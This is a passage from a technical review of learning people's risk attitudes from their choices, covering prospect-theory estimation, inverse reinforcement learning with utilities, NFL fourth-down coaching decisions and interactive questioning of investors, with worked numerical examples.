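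E[v(r − y₀ + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))] = 0

This is also the equation for a passenger whose reference point is zero and whose rewards are all lower by y₀. The reduction would not affect behaviour if every episode had the same number of steps, but riding ends the episode, so a passenger who waits incurs the reduction more often. Without discounting, this is equivalent to lowering only the reward for each period of waiting by y₀. With y₀ = 0.5, the advantage of riding immediately grows from 0.5 to 1, and a learner that assumes a reference point of zero will overestimate how much of a hurry the passenger is in.

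The accepted manuscript of Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019) lists estimating the reference point as an open question. Experimenters can't assume that people adopt the reference point offered to them. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, fitted the full theory to undergraduates and MBA students who faced real losses. Most of the students behaved as if they were evaluating the net payment, even when the experimenters presented part of it as a loss.

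Suppose an experimenter gives such a person $20 and then offers a coin flip to win $12 or lose $10. The person sees an even chance of ending with $32 or $10, an average of $21, and accepts. A learner that counts the $10 as a loss will infer that λ is below 1.2, but the same person might be strongly averse to losing money they arrived with.

### Recovering loss aversion from simulated choices

Psychologists have simulated people with known prospect theory parameters, then fitted the theory to their choices to test whether it recovers those parameters. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, found that without constraints on the parameters, unequal exponents for gains (α) and losses (η) can produce loss aversion without λ. For example, with λ = 1, α = 0.8 and η = 1, losing $100 counts 2.5 times as much as winning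 $100.

Walasek and Stewart, in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, removed this problem by setting both exponents to 1. They studied a popular experiment in which people accept or reject a series of coin flips, and modelled the log-odds of accepting as

b + m(gain − λ · loss)

Here m measures how sharply choices respond to the amounts, and b is a general inclination to accept, whatever the amounts are. Walasek and Stewart regard b as a bias, but a learner could also interpret b/m as a reward for accepting. Their simulations therefore test whether a learner can separate a simple reward from loss aversion by observing choices when the model is exactly right.

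Two hypothetical people illustrate why this is hard. One has λ = 1.5 and no inclination to accept or reject gambles for their own sake. The other has λ = 2 and gains 4 from accepting any gamble. Both are indifferent to a gamble that wins $12 or loses $8. When the gain is $20, the first accepts losses up to $13.33 and the second up to $12. When the gain is $4, the limits are $2.67 and $4. The two accept nearly the same number of gambles, so the learner has to tell them apart by the few that only one of them would accept, and random errors can easily hide that difference.

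Walasek and Stewart simulated 50 experiments, each with 100 gambles, for each of several thousand parameter combinations. When the true λ was 2.25, the estimate was below 1.99 in 30 per cent of cases and above 2.62 in another 30 per cent. Estimates of λ and b tended to be too high or too low together. But the learner almost perfectly recovered the share of gambles that a person would accept.

The estimates improved slowly with more data. For a simulated person with a true λ of about 1.26, the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.21 after 64 choices and 0.07 after 640. Most published studies use between 64 and 256 choices. At least for this person, 640 choices give a usable estimate, so the "cannot" in the title seems too strong as a statement of principle. But few experimenters could ask one person that many questions, and a learner watching ordinary passengers would need a long time to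 see that many comparable decisions.

Some researchers fit everyone in a group together, so that information about the others steadies each person's estimate. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* reports that this makes individual estimates significantly more reliable. *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation* compared choices that people made on two occasions and found mixed results, which depended on the measure of success. Pooling people reduces the effect of noise, but it can't remove an exact exchange such as the one between λ and the unit of reward, because the same exchange is possible for every member of the group. Changing the questions can remove it. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* gives a way to check before an experiment which parameters its design will recover, by calculating how much the predicted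 choices respond to each one.

### When more risk aversion predicts more risk-taking

Softmax choice can create another problem even when the reward, the reference point and the probabilities are all known. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, showed that a model with more risk aversion can predict a *higher* chance of taking the riskier option. An example in their 2015 working paper is a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and otherwise $1. The utility function is

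U(x) = x^(1−ω)/(1 − ω), or log x when ω = 1

where a higher ω means more risk aversion. Someone who never makes mistakes takes the gamble when ω is below 0.19. The second column below gives the probability of taking the gamble when the softmax acts on expected utility, with a temperature of 1.

| Risk aversion ω | Noise in utility | Noise in ω |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
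| 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

The probability falls until ω reaches 0.75 and then rises towards one half. As ω increases, the utility function flattens over most of this range of payoffs, so the difference in expected utility eventually shrinks. The noise stays the same size, so it increasingly determines the choice. The model therefore treats an extremely cautious person as almost indifferent.

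If someone chooses the gamble 25 per cent of the time, a learner can't determine whether ω is 0.5 or about 1.15. With this temperature, no value of ω fits someone who takes the gamble only 10 per cent of the time. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem arises for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier, with this utility function or an exponential one, and for any noise that is independent and identically distributed across options. Larger payoffs make the problem worse because they move the turning point down towards the level of ω at which the person is indifferent.

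They fix this by putting the noise in the risk attitude. In each choice, the person's ω varies randomly around its usual value, and the person then chooses without error. They take the riskier gamble when ω is below 0.19, so the chance of taking it always falls as the usual ω rises. The last column of the table shows this for a logistic distribution.

The choice of noise affects estimates from real data. Apesteguia and Ballester fitted both models to the choices of 253 people in an earlier experiment. The average ω was 0.66 with noise in utility and 0.75 with noise in ω. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, so the standard model, which puts the noise in utility, understates their risk aversion the most. However, if one option is better at every level of risk aversion, the model with noise in ω gives the other a probability of zero, so a single careless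 choice is enough to refute it.

The economist Nathaniel Wilcox proposed a different remedy, contextual utility, which rescales utility differences by the range of outcomes on offer. Apesteguia and Ballester show that it works for the three-outcome gambles Wilcox considered, but not for gambles with more outcomes.

Ratliff and Mazumdar's model avoids part of the problem. In a single decision, Q is the certain reward that the passenger considers as good as the option, so greater loss aversion lowers the value of a gamble but not that of a sure reward. The chance of gambling then falls, as it should. But the problem returns when both options are risky and share the same worst outcome. Suppose one option pays 10 or 0 with equal probability, and a safer one pays 5 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. With exponents of 1 and a temperature of 1, the chance of choosing the riskier option falls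 from 62 per cent at λ = 1 to 17 per cent at λ = 6, then rises to 25 per cent at λ = 20, because both values are approaching zero. The model could instead let λ vary from one decision to the next, but the learner would then have to solve the equation for Q again for every possible value of λ.

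## Risk attitude inferred when the reward is taken as known

Like Ratliff and Mazumdar, Lazzati and Metelli give the learner the reward. They ask how much the learner can infer about the expert's attitude to risk if it assumes only that the expert maximises the expectation of some increasing function of the return. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also takes the reward as given, but it studies American football coaches, and it is much less clear what coaches value.

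### Why past winnings matter

In Lazzati and Metelli's model, an episode has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the expert maximises E[U(G)] for some continuous and strictly increasing U. Shifting U or multiplying it by a positive constant would not affect behaviour, so they fix U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H.

Because U applies to the total, past winnings can affect the next choice, as they did for the expert in pair A. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of choosing between €50 for sure and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if their wallet is empty, but think the gamble makes more sense for someone who already has €1,000 in it.

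Suppose the gamble pays off with probability 0.4 and U is the square root. With an empty wallet, the person takes the sure €50, because its utility is √50, about 7.07, while the gamble's expected utility is 0.4 × √150, about 4.90. With €1,000 in the wallet, the same person gambles, because the sure option's utility is √1,050, about 32.40, while the gamble's expected utility is 0.4 × √1,150 + 0.6 × √1,000, about 32.54.

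Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that an expert's choice depends only on the current state. If this person starts half of all episodes with €1,000 and the state leaves out how much money they have, they will appear to gamble half the time. Under a softmax model, this would imply that they are indifferent and choose at random. The problem does not arise under entropic risk, because earlier rewards do not affect the expert's choices.

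We can find the best policy for a general U by adding the accumulated reward y to the state. The expert then receives U(y) at the end of the episode and nothing before that. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, which we can solve by working backwards from the last step.

Ignoring past rewards can be costly. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's proofs, the expert has collected either 1 or 0, with equal probability, and can take 0.5 for sure or gamble on getting 1 with probability 0.65. The returns 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 have utilities of 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 and 3.99. An expert who gambles only after collecting 1 has an expected utility of 3.0, while every policy that ignores the past gives 2.6. (Their proposition puts the loss at 0.5, but these values give 0.4.)

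Since U plays no role when the dynamics are deterministic, the learner has to rely on choices that involve chance.

### What one choice reveals

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the feasible set with a two-step episode in which the expert chooses between two actions. We will call them A and B. These are the probabilities of each return:

| Return | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
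| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.35 | 1.40 |

The expert chooses A. Since U(2) = 2, this choice is optimal when

0.2 + 0.5·U(1.5) + 0.4·U(1) ≥ 0.8·U(1.5) + 0.2·U(1)

which we can rearrange as

U(1.5) − U(1) ≤ (2 − U(1))/3

So at most a third of the rise in utility between returns of 1 and 2 can come before 1.5. With a linear U, half of the rise would come before 1.5, and with a concave U at least half would, so this single choice rules out both risk neutrality and risk aversion. It also rules out two thirds of the area in a plot of all possible pairs of values for U(1) and U(1.5).

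The remaining third still contains very different experts. An expert with U(1) = 0.2 and U(1.5) = 0.5 likes risk at every level of return. An expert with U(1) = 1.6 and U(1.5) = 1.7 cares a lot about reaching 1 and much less about anything beyond it. Suppose both can choose between a sure return of 1 and a coin flip between 2 and nothing. The coin flip has an expected utility of 1, so the expert with U(1) = 0.2 takes it and the expert with U(1) = 1.6 refuses.

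### When the wrong feasible utility does harm

Lazzati and Metelli prove four propositions about what can go wrong if a learner picks an arbitrary utility from the feasible set. The first is about predicting the expert's behaviour under new dynamics.

In their proof, one action gives returns of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 with equal probability, and the alternative is a coin flip between 0.25 and 0.75. Both average 0.5, and the expert chooses the action with four possible returns. A utility is then feasible whenever U(1) is at least U(0.25) + U(0.75). Both of these qualify:

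| Return | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| U₂ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

Now the dynamics change so that the alternative gives 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. Its expected utility is 0.597 under both U₁ and U₂. The original action is worth 0.505 under U₁ and 0.748 under U₂, so an expert with U₁ switches to the alternative, while one with U₂ keeps the original action. The change makes no new returns possible, so the disagreement cannot come from outcomes the expert never faced before.

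The other propositions show that:

- Two feasible utilities can also predict different behaviour when the rewards change and the dynamics stay the same.
- A policy can be optimal or nearly optimal under one feasible utility and fall short by at least 1 under another, which is half the range of U in a two-step episode. In the proof, the expert takes a sure 0.5 over a 9 per cent chance of 1. One feasible utility makes these options equally good, while another makes the sure reward 11 times as good. A machine that relied on the wrong one might gamble on the expert's behalf.
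- Two feasible utilities can assign values to the same policy that differ by 1. An expert who can have a sure 2 will never settle for a sure 1, so the choice doesn't show whether U(1) is 0.1 or 1.1.

Lazzati and Metelli note that a machine could avoid the imitation problem by copying the expert's actions directly. But this doesn't help when the environment changes.

All four propositions are claims that a harmful case exists, and their proofs use fairly extreme utilities. For example, an expert with U₁ cares about almost nothing except reaching a return of 1. The propositions do not show how often the ambiguity would matter for utilities that people actually have. A learner could exclude U₁ by assuming that U has a simple form such as a power function, but it would need a justification for that assumption.

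### Identifying the utility from every environment

Lazzati and Metelli also prove that the learner can identify U exactly if it sees all the optimal deterministic policies for every combination of dynamics and rewards. The result requires at least three states, two actions and two steps.

The proof uses gambles that we can easily work through for a two-step episode. The learner offers the expert a sure return of 1.5 or a gamble between 2 and 1, and varies the probability of 2 until both options are optimal. It does the same with a sure 1 against a gamble between 1.5 and 0.5, and with a sure 0.5 against a gamble between 1 and 0. Suppose the expert is indifferent when the better outcome has a probability of 0.543, 0.566 and 0.707 respectively. Then

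U(1.5) = 0.543 × 2 + 0.457·U(1)

U(1) = 0.566·U(1.5) + 0.434·U(0.5)

U(0.5) = 0.707·U(1)

The solution is U(0.5) = 1.00, U(1) = 1.41 and U(1.5) = 1.73, which are the values of √(2G). After finding U(1), the learner can find the utility of any other return with just one more gamble.

The model doesn't allow the simpler comparison of a sure 1 with a gamble between 2 and 0, because both of the gamble's outcomes follow the same first action and so share its reward. That reward would have to be 1 for a return of 2 and 0 for a return of 0.

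The premise of this result is very strong, because no expert demonstrates in every possible environment and an indifferent expert usually shows only one of their optimal policies. The second problem is easier to solve. A learner that can choose the probabilities can halve the range containing the switching point with each question, so ten answers locate it to within 0.001. Controlling the environments is harder, since it is possible with investors who answer designed questions but not with people going about their lives. The learner must also know the reward in each new environment, and the expert must care only about that reward.

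### Testing a utility and finding one

Lazzati and Metelli provide two algorithms for finite data. CATY-UL tests whether a proposed utility fits the demonstrations, and TRACTOR-UL finds a utility that does. Both algorithms start by sampling each action many times to estimate the dynamics. They also round rewards to a grid, because otherwise the number of possible reward totals could grow exponentially with episode length.

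CATY-UL takes four steps to test a utility U:

1. It estimates how often the expert obtains each return, and uses this to calculate the expert's expected utility under U.
2. It calculates the highest expected utility that any policy could achieve, with the accumulated reward included in the state.
3. It subtracts the expert's expected utility from the highest possible one, and adds up the differences over all environments.
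4. It accepts U if the sum is no greater than a chosen threshold.

In the example with actions A and B, the expert gets 1.35 under a linear U and the best policy gets 1.40, a gap of 0.05. CATY-UL would accept risk neutrality with a threshold of 0.1 and reject it with a threshold of 0.01. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data, the algorithm is very likely to classify a utility correctly unless its sum lies within a margin ε of the threshold. Halving ε takes about four times as many demonstrations for a single utility, and about 16 times as many if the guarantee must cover a whole set of utilities at once.

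TRACTOR-UL starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly:

1. It finds the best policy for the current U in each environment.
2. It simulates this policy and compares the resulting returns with the expert's.
3. It lowers U at returns that the simulated policy produces more often than the expert does, and raises U at returns that the expert produces more often.
4. It replaces the result with the closest function that never decreases, is not too steep and has the right values at both ends.

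The algorithm returns the average of all its guesses for U. Suppose it starts with a linear U in our example. The best policy is then B, which gives a return of 1.5 more often than the expert does and a return of 1 less often. With a step size of 0.5, U(1) rises from 1 to 1.1 and U(1.5) falls from 1.5 to 1.35. A now has an expected utility of 1.315 and B has 1.30, so the best policy matches the expert's choice and further steps leave U unchanged.

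If the algorithm had started with U(1) = 0.2 and U(1.5) = 0.5, it would have returned that utility unchanged, because it already fits the data. The learned utility therefore depends on the starting point as well as on the expert, so with data from only one environment, its shape is not a reliable description of the expert's attitude to risk.

### Fifteen people and their accumulated rewards

To test the model, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step problem with monetary rewards. The participants knew exactly how the problem worked. They gave an answer for each state, each step and each amount of money already collected.

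Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on the amount already collected. A learner that ignored past winnings would therefore misdescribe most of this group, even in a very small problem. But lab members may know more decision theory than most people, and the questions may have suggested that past winnings should matter. Even if these 15 people were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 38 and 88 per cent.

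The result is also only weak evidence for expected utility in particular. An expert who minimises the CVaR of a total cost also has to keep track of past costs, and careless answers can vary with the accumulated amount by chance. To support expected utility, researchers would need to show that a utility learned from someone's answers in one problem predicts their answers in another.

When Lazzati and Metelli ran TRACTOR-UL on the participants' answers, it converged fastest with very large steps, and the best step size for one participant was 100. They attribute this to the use of a single environment, which leaves so many feasible utilities that even a crude search soon finds one. In simulations with several environments, the best step size could be much smaller.

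### If the reward is unknown as well

Lazzati and Metelli leave learning the reward and utility together to future work. It is unclear whether anyone has since done this for their model. The driving studies inferred both, but in a simpler environment where the driver's actions could not affect what the leader did next. Lazzati and Metelli also discuss a different approach by Shah and colleagues (2019), who train a neural network to imitate how the expert plans. Such a network could in principle represent any attitude to risk, but it needs many demonstrations, possibly from many environments, and it doesn't produce a utility function that people could inspect or reuse.

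Additive rewards can in principle make both the reward and the utility identifiable if the expert faces enough different choices. But with only a few choices, even a small error in the reward can change the conclusion. In our example, B gives an immediate reward of 0.5. If the expert values it at 0.45, A and B have the same average return, and a risk-neutral expert could choose A. If the expert values it at 0.3, even a risk-averse expert with a square-root utility would choose A. A learner that assumes the value is 0.5 would infer that all these experts like risk.

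### Football coaches on fourth down

In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball 10 yards. If it has not succeeded after three, the coach decides how to use the fourth. The team can "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponent takes over the ball where it is. It can punt, kicking the ball away so that the opponent starts from further back. If it is close enough to the goalposts, it can also try a field goal, worth three points.

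Statisticians have found for decades that coaches in the National Football League kick too often. Sandholtz and colleagues cite one estimate that the average team would win about 0.4 more games a year without this caution. They used public records of every play in the league from 2014 to 2022 to infer what attitude to risk would make the coaches' decisions optimal.

They modelled the game as a Markov decision process. The state consists of the team with the ball, the down, the field position to the nearest 10 yards and the yards still to gain. The reward is 6.95 for a touchdown, 3 for a field goal and −2 for conceding a safety, with the signs reversed for the other team. A touchdown is worth six points, and the extra 0.95 is the average value of the bonus-point attempt that follows.

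For each possible result of a fourth-down play, Sandholtz and colleagues add the points scored on that play to the expected difference in points over the rest of the game, assuming both teams then play like the league average. This gives a distribution of values for each action. The coach in their model chooses the action whose distribution has the highest τ-quantile, which is the value that the result falls at or below with probability of about τ. A coach with a low τ focuses on bad results.

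Suppose a team with the ball in its own half can go for it or punt. Going for it leads to a situation worth +2 points with probability 0.5 and −2 otherwise, while punting leads to one worth about −0.5. Going for it is better on average, but its τ-quantile is −2 for any τ up to 0.5. A coach who punts must therefore have a τ of 0.5 or less, and one who goes for it must have a higher τ.

Unlike Lazzati and Metelli, Sandholtz and colleagues apply the risk attitude only to the uncertainty about the next play, and the rest of the game enters their model as an average. They argue that applying it to the total over the whole game would assume that coaches have the same τ for every later decision, when coaches are known to be unusually cautious on fourth down.

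Sandholtz and colleagues estimate τ by finding the value that correctly predicts the largest share of coaches' decisions. In some situations coaches rarely go for it on fourth down, so there is little data on what would happen if they did. The researchers therefore add results from third-down plays and smooth the estimates across similar situations.

### What the estimates show

Sandholtz and colleagues estimate one τ for each half of the field. Many values of τ imply the same decisions, so they report the median of the values that fit best. They repeat the calculation on 200 random resamples of the games and restrict the estimates to between 0.2 and 0.8. If a coach always punts, fourth-down decisions can't distinguish a τ of 0.2 from one of 0.01.

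They compare the coaches with two benchmarks, estimating τ for each as if it were a coach. One is a policy that maximises expected points, and the other is the 4th Down Bot, a statistical model that recommends whatever gives the best chance of winning.

Coaches generally behave as if maximising a low quantile. Their estimated τ is below the bot's in both halves of the field and at almost every level of win probability. They take more risks in the opponent's half than in their own, especially when they are likely to lose. In their own half, no coach has a median estimate above that of the policy that maximises expected points. In the opponent's half, about half the coaches appear to seek risk when their chance of winning is below 20 per cent.

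The estimates also rose over the nine seasons. After adjusting for team strength and field position, coaches whose τ was 0.1 higher gained about 0.08 more points per fourth-down play on average. However, the whole regression explains only about 6 per cent of the variation, so τ is a poor guide to how well a coach does in a given season.

### When a wrong reward looks like risk aversion

These estimates describe attitudes to risk only if coaches value what the model assumes they value. The review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. If the researcher fixes the reward in advance, those beliefs and constraints affect the estimated risk attitude instead.

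The most obvious problem is that coaches want to win, and points are only a means to that end. Suppose a team is four points behind on the last play of a game. A field goal attempt would succeed 95 per cent of the time, but the team would still lose. A touchdown would win the game, but an attempt would succeed only 20 per cent of the time. The field goal attempt is worth 2.85 points on average and the touchdown attempt 1.39. A coach who tries for the touchdown is right, but a learner that takes points as the reward would infer a τ above 0.8, which indicates an extreme appetite for risk.

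To address this problem, Sandholtz and colleagues group decisions by win probability and include the bot as a benchmark. When a team's chance of winning is below 5 per cent, coaches take about as much risk as the bot on decisions in the opponent's half. These choices look risk-seeking if the reward is points, but a coach who only wants to win could make them too.

The gap between coaches and the bot in other situations is harder to explain, and risk aversion can't explain it if winning is all that matters. Ignoring ties, a game then returns either 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, so every increasing utility function ranks policies by their probability of winning. A coach who knows the odds and gives up some chance of winning must care about something else, such as the score or what people will say afterwards. Alternatively, the coach may misjudge the odds, or the bot may be wrong. Sandholtz and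 colleagues cite evidence that statistical models recommend going for it too often, partly because the teams that go for it tend to be those most likely to succeed.

Fear of blame would produce the same cautious decisions. In the earlier example of the team in its own half, success is worth +2, failure −2 and a punt −0.5, so a coach who maximises expected points should go for it whenever the chance of success is above 37.5 per cent. If the coach also expects criticism that feels as bad as losing two more points after a failed attempt, but none after a punt, they will go for it only when the chance is above 58.3 per cent. A learner whose assumed reward omits the criticism will infer a τ of 0.42 instead of 0.625. The coach will therefore look cautious, despite being risk-neutral about everything they care about.

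Sandholtz and colleagues acknowledge that a coach's true objective may combine win probability, points, social conformity and past experience. They defend the quantile model by arguing that it explains most decisions well and that its estimates are informative about risk. In their conclusion, they go further and say the method can reveal *why* coaches decide as they do. The evidence doesn't support that claim, because we would also expect the model to fit well if coaches feared blame.

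The increase in τ over time is just as hard to interpret. Coaches may have become more comfortable with risk. They may also have learned from statisticians that their odds were better than they thought, or found that going for it was easier to defend once other coaches were doing it. Comparing coaches with different levels of job security could help separate these explanations. If fear of blame explains their caution, coaches with secure jobs should be bolder, whereas a dislike of variable scores has no obvious connection to job security.

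An incomplete reward can also make people look less risk-averse than they are. *Outside options and risk attitude* (2025) studies people who have alternatives that the researcher doesn't know about. Suppose someone whose utility is the square root of money can take £36 for sure or flip a coin for £100 or nothing. The sure option has utility 6 and the coin flip has expected utility 5, so they take the £36. But if they can get £16 elsewhere whenever they win nothing, the coin flip's expected utility rises to 7 and they choose it. A learner that assumes a power function and leaves out the fallback will infer an exponent above 0.68, when the true value is 0.5. The paper shows that in such cases the apparent risk aversion is a lower bound on the true risk aversion, and that in its main example a researcher can't learn anything about the outside options from the choices.

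### Checking the assumed reward

A learner can sometimes detect that the assumed reward is wrong. In Lazzati and Metelli's model, one utility function has to explain the expert's behaviour in every environment. If none does, even after allowing for errors in the data, the reward or some other part of the model must be wrong. No increasing utility explains an expert who turns down a higher sure return for a lower one, so choices between sure returns are a good first check.

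Allowing τ to vary removes much of this check in the football study. Sandholtz and colleagues find different values of τ for different halves of the field, levels of win probability and parts of the game, and they interpret these as different attitudes to risk. But the differences could also mean that a single quantile of points is the wrong objective. When they divided the field situations into three or more groups, each with its own τ, they found that they could group situations by their most common decision. The best groupings then all fitted equally well, so the fit could no longer show whether the model was right.

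Even the bot has a higher τ in the opponent's half, although its goal is the same everywhere. This surprised Sandholtz and colleagues, who suggest that bias in the data and the complexity of the bot's model may explain it. A simpler reason may be that a quantile ignores how much better or worse the outcomes are. In our example from the team's own half, a coach who maximises expected points switches at a 37.5 per cent chance of success, which corresponds to a τ of 0.625. If success in the opponent's half is worth +3, failure −1 and a kick 0, the same coach would switch at 25 per cent, which corresponds to a τ of 0.75. The coach's attitude to risk has not changed, but the learner would infer that the coach is bolder in the opponent's half.

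## Investors who answer designed questions

An automated investment adviser can choose what to ask a new client and base each question on the answers so far, whereas a football coach has to deal with whatever situation the game produces. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal used such questions in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) to infer an investor's cost function and risk attitude together.

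In their model, each action leads to each outcome x with some probability, and each outcome has a cost C(x). The investor chooses the action with the lowest ρ(C(X)), where ρ is a spectral risk measure, a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. This is the same as a distortion risk measure with a concave g. In a second version the investor keeps acting forever, and values a state at its own cost plus the discounted risk of what follows:

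V(x) = C(x) + γρ(V(X′))

The results rest on three assumptions:

- There are at least three outcomes and two actions. With only two outcomes, every investor would pick the action with the smaller chance of the worse one.
- No two outcomes have the same cost, the lowest cost is 0 and the highest is 1. Fixing the ends is only a choice of units, because a coherent risk measure ranks actions the same way in any unit.
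- The slope of g at zero is finite, so there is a limit to how much the investor inflates the probability of rare disasters.

Theorem 3.2 shows that, in a single choice, for any two different pairs of cost function and risk measure, there are probabilities under which no action is best for both pairs. Cheng and colleagues call an environment with such probabilities a distinguishing environment. Theorem 3.3 extends the result to repeated choices, where the discount factor γ is a third unknown. Lazzati and Metelli needed the expert's behaviour in every environment to identify a utility function, but here one well-chosen environment is enough to rule out any given alternative.

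### A question that separates two investors

Suppose an investment can lose nothing, £1,000 or £2,000 in a year. Maria minimises CVaR at α = 0.5, and her cost is proportional to the loss, so a £1,000 loss has a cost of 0.5 for her. Tom is risk-neutral, but his cost is proportional to the square of the loss, so the same loss has a cost of 0.25 for him.

We could ask Maria and Tom whether they would rather lose £1,000 for certain or take a chance q of losing £2,000. Maria compares 0.5 with 2q and Tom compares 0.25 with q. Both switch when q is 25 per cent, so no question of this kind will tell them apart.

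Now make the smaller loss uncertain too. These are the risks each of them assigns to two options:

| | 50% chance of losing £1,000 | 20% chance of losing £2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Tom | 0.125 | 0.2 |

Maria takes the chance of losing £2,000 and Tom takes the chance of losing £1,000, so this is a distinguishing environment. Maria considers only the worst half of cases. Reducing the probability of the £1,000 loss from 100 to 50 per cent does not make the risk any more acceptable to her, because she would still lose £1,000 in every one of those cases. Any probability of losing £2,000 between 12.5 and 25 per cent would have led them to choose differently.

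The proof of Theorem 3.2 uses questions of this form. If the middle outcome costs c, an investor is indifferent between a probability p of it and a probability q of the worst outcome when g(q) = c·g(p). The questions start at p = 1, and each matching q becomes the next p, so each step multiplies g by c. If two investors with different values of c were indifferent at all the same points, one investor's g would keep growing relative to the other's as the probabilities shrank. That investor's g would then have infinite slope at zero, violating the third assumption. A similar argument covers investors who have the same c but different risk measures.

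The third assumption matters for this proof. If Sofia's cost is proportional to money, like Maria's, but her distortion is g(p) = √p, which is infinitely steep at zero, she gives the same answer as Tom to every question of this form, because 0.5√p is less than √q exactly when 0.25p is less than q. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether the learner could identify people like Sofia. A richer question does separate her from Tom, such as a choice between a certain loss of £1,000 and a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of losing £1,000 and a 10 per cent chance of losing £2,000. The gamble's risk is 0.225 for Tom, who takes it, and 0.545 for Sofia, who prefers the certain loss at 0.5. So the assumption may be stronger than identification requires.

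For the repeated version, Cheng and colleagues first make the next outcome depend only on the action and not on the current state. Every step then poses the same one-period question, so Theorem 3.2 applies. That leaves investors who differ only in γ. Suppose two people share Maria's costs and risk measure, but one has γ = 0.2 and the other 0.4. They hold an investment that loses £1,000 every year. They can keep it, or get out by accepting a 36 per cent chance of losing £2,000 next year, with no losses after that. Keeping it costs 0.625 for the person with γ = 0.2 and getting out costs 0.644, so this person stays. The person with γ = 0.4 gets out, because the costs are 0.833 and 0.788. (The environment in the published proof makes the large loss certain, and then both of these people would stay. Making the loss uncertain repairs the argument.)

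### What these questions separate

We saw earlier that no choice between gambles on single prizes can show how the composite u divides into reward and utility. Theorem 3.2 does not contradict this. Tom would accept a certain loss of £1,000 to avoid a 30 per cent chance of losing £2,000, an average loss of £600. Most economists would call him risk-averse. But the learner's risk measures can only distort probabilities, and Tom does not distort them, so the learner classifies him as risk-neutral with steeply rising costs.

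Tom's answers would be the same if he valued each extra dollar equally and disliked risk, so the inferred cost function may still contain risk aversion. The repeated version adds up costs over time, but it assumes there is no utility function.

### From answers to weights

The learner starts with a finite list of candidates, each with its own cost function, risk measure and, in the repeated version, discount factor. After each answer it calculates the regret under every candidate ℓ, meaning how much more risk the chosen action carries than the best one:

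Φ(a; ℓ) = ρ_ℓ(C_ℓ(X_a)) − the minimum over b of ρ_ℓ(C_ℓ(X_b))

The weight of a candidate after N answers is proportional to

exp(−k(Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_N))

where k sets how quickly the learner reacts. If the investor makes no mistakes, the true candidate never has any regret. Suppose the investor is Maria and the list contains only Maria and Tom. Her choice in the table has a regret of 0.075 under Tom's preferences. With k = 4, this multiplies Tom's weight by 0.74, and Maria's share rises from 50 to 57 per cent. Ten such answers bring it to 95 per cent. With k = 10, four are enough.

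Cheng and colleagues prove that the true candidate's share approaches one even if the learner picks environments at random. Each distinguishing environment sits in a region of similar ones that also produce regret under the false candidate. Random picks keep landing in that region, so the false candidate's regret grows without limit. Since the list of candidates is finite, this happens to every false candidate.

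The learner can speed up learning by choosing questions with high distinguishing power. A question's distinguishing power between two candidates is the product of their regrets, where each candidate's regret is what it would lose by making the other's choice. For the question in the table, this is 0.1 × 0.075 = 0.0075, close to the maximum of about 0.0078 for questions of that form. One design rule picks the question that best separates the two candidates with the highest weights. Another picks the question with the highest average distinguishing power over pairs of candidates drawn according to their weights.

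### How hard the simulations were

Cheng and colleagues tested these rules on simulated investors with three outcomes, two actions and 500 environments to choose from. The true investor gave a weight of 0.25 to the mean cost and 0.75 to the mean of the worst 70 per cent of outcomes. The list had 36 candidates. Over 25 runs, random questions took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the true investor, and both design rules were much faster. When the discount factor was also unknown, all the methods took longer, and the rule that averages over pairs gave more consistent results than the one that compares the two leading candidates.

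These tests were easier than the theorems might suggest. The candidates' cost functions all used the values 0, 0.5 and 1, and differed only in which outcome had which cost, so two choices between guaranteed outcomes would have revealed the right cost function. The middle cost was always 0.5, so the learner never had to tell a Maria from a Tom, whose costs have the same order but different spacing. The simulations show that designed questions help find the risk measure, but give little evidence on whether they can separate it from the size of the costs.

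In a further test, the list of candidates left out the true investor, who minimised the mean of the worst 76 per cent of outcomes. The candidates' levels were four points apart and included 74 and 78. The learner was undecided at first and then settled on one of these two when the questions were designed, but it never settled when they were random. Cheng and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer designed questions, but 76 is exactly halfway between 74 and 78, so staying undecided was arguably better.

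Such a case would not show up in the weights, which always add up to one, but it would show up in the total regret. If even the best candidate accumulates regret, then either the investor makes mistakes or the true candidate isn't on the list.

### What the finite list contributes

Theorem 3.2 compares any two investors who satisfy the assumptions, whether or not they are on a list. So a learner that knew the answer to every possible question could identify the costs and the risk measure exactly without a list. The list makes it simple to prove a guarantee for random questions, because it keeps the candidates a minimum distance apart.

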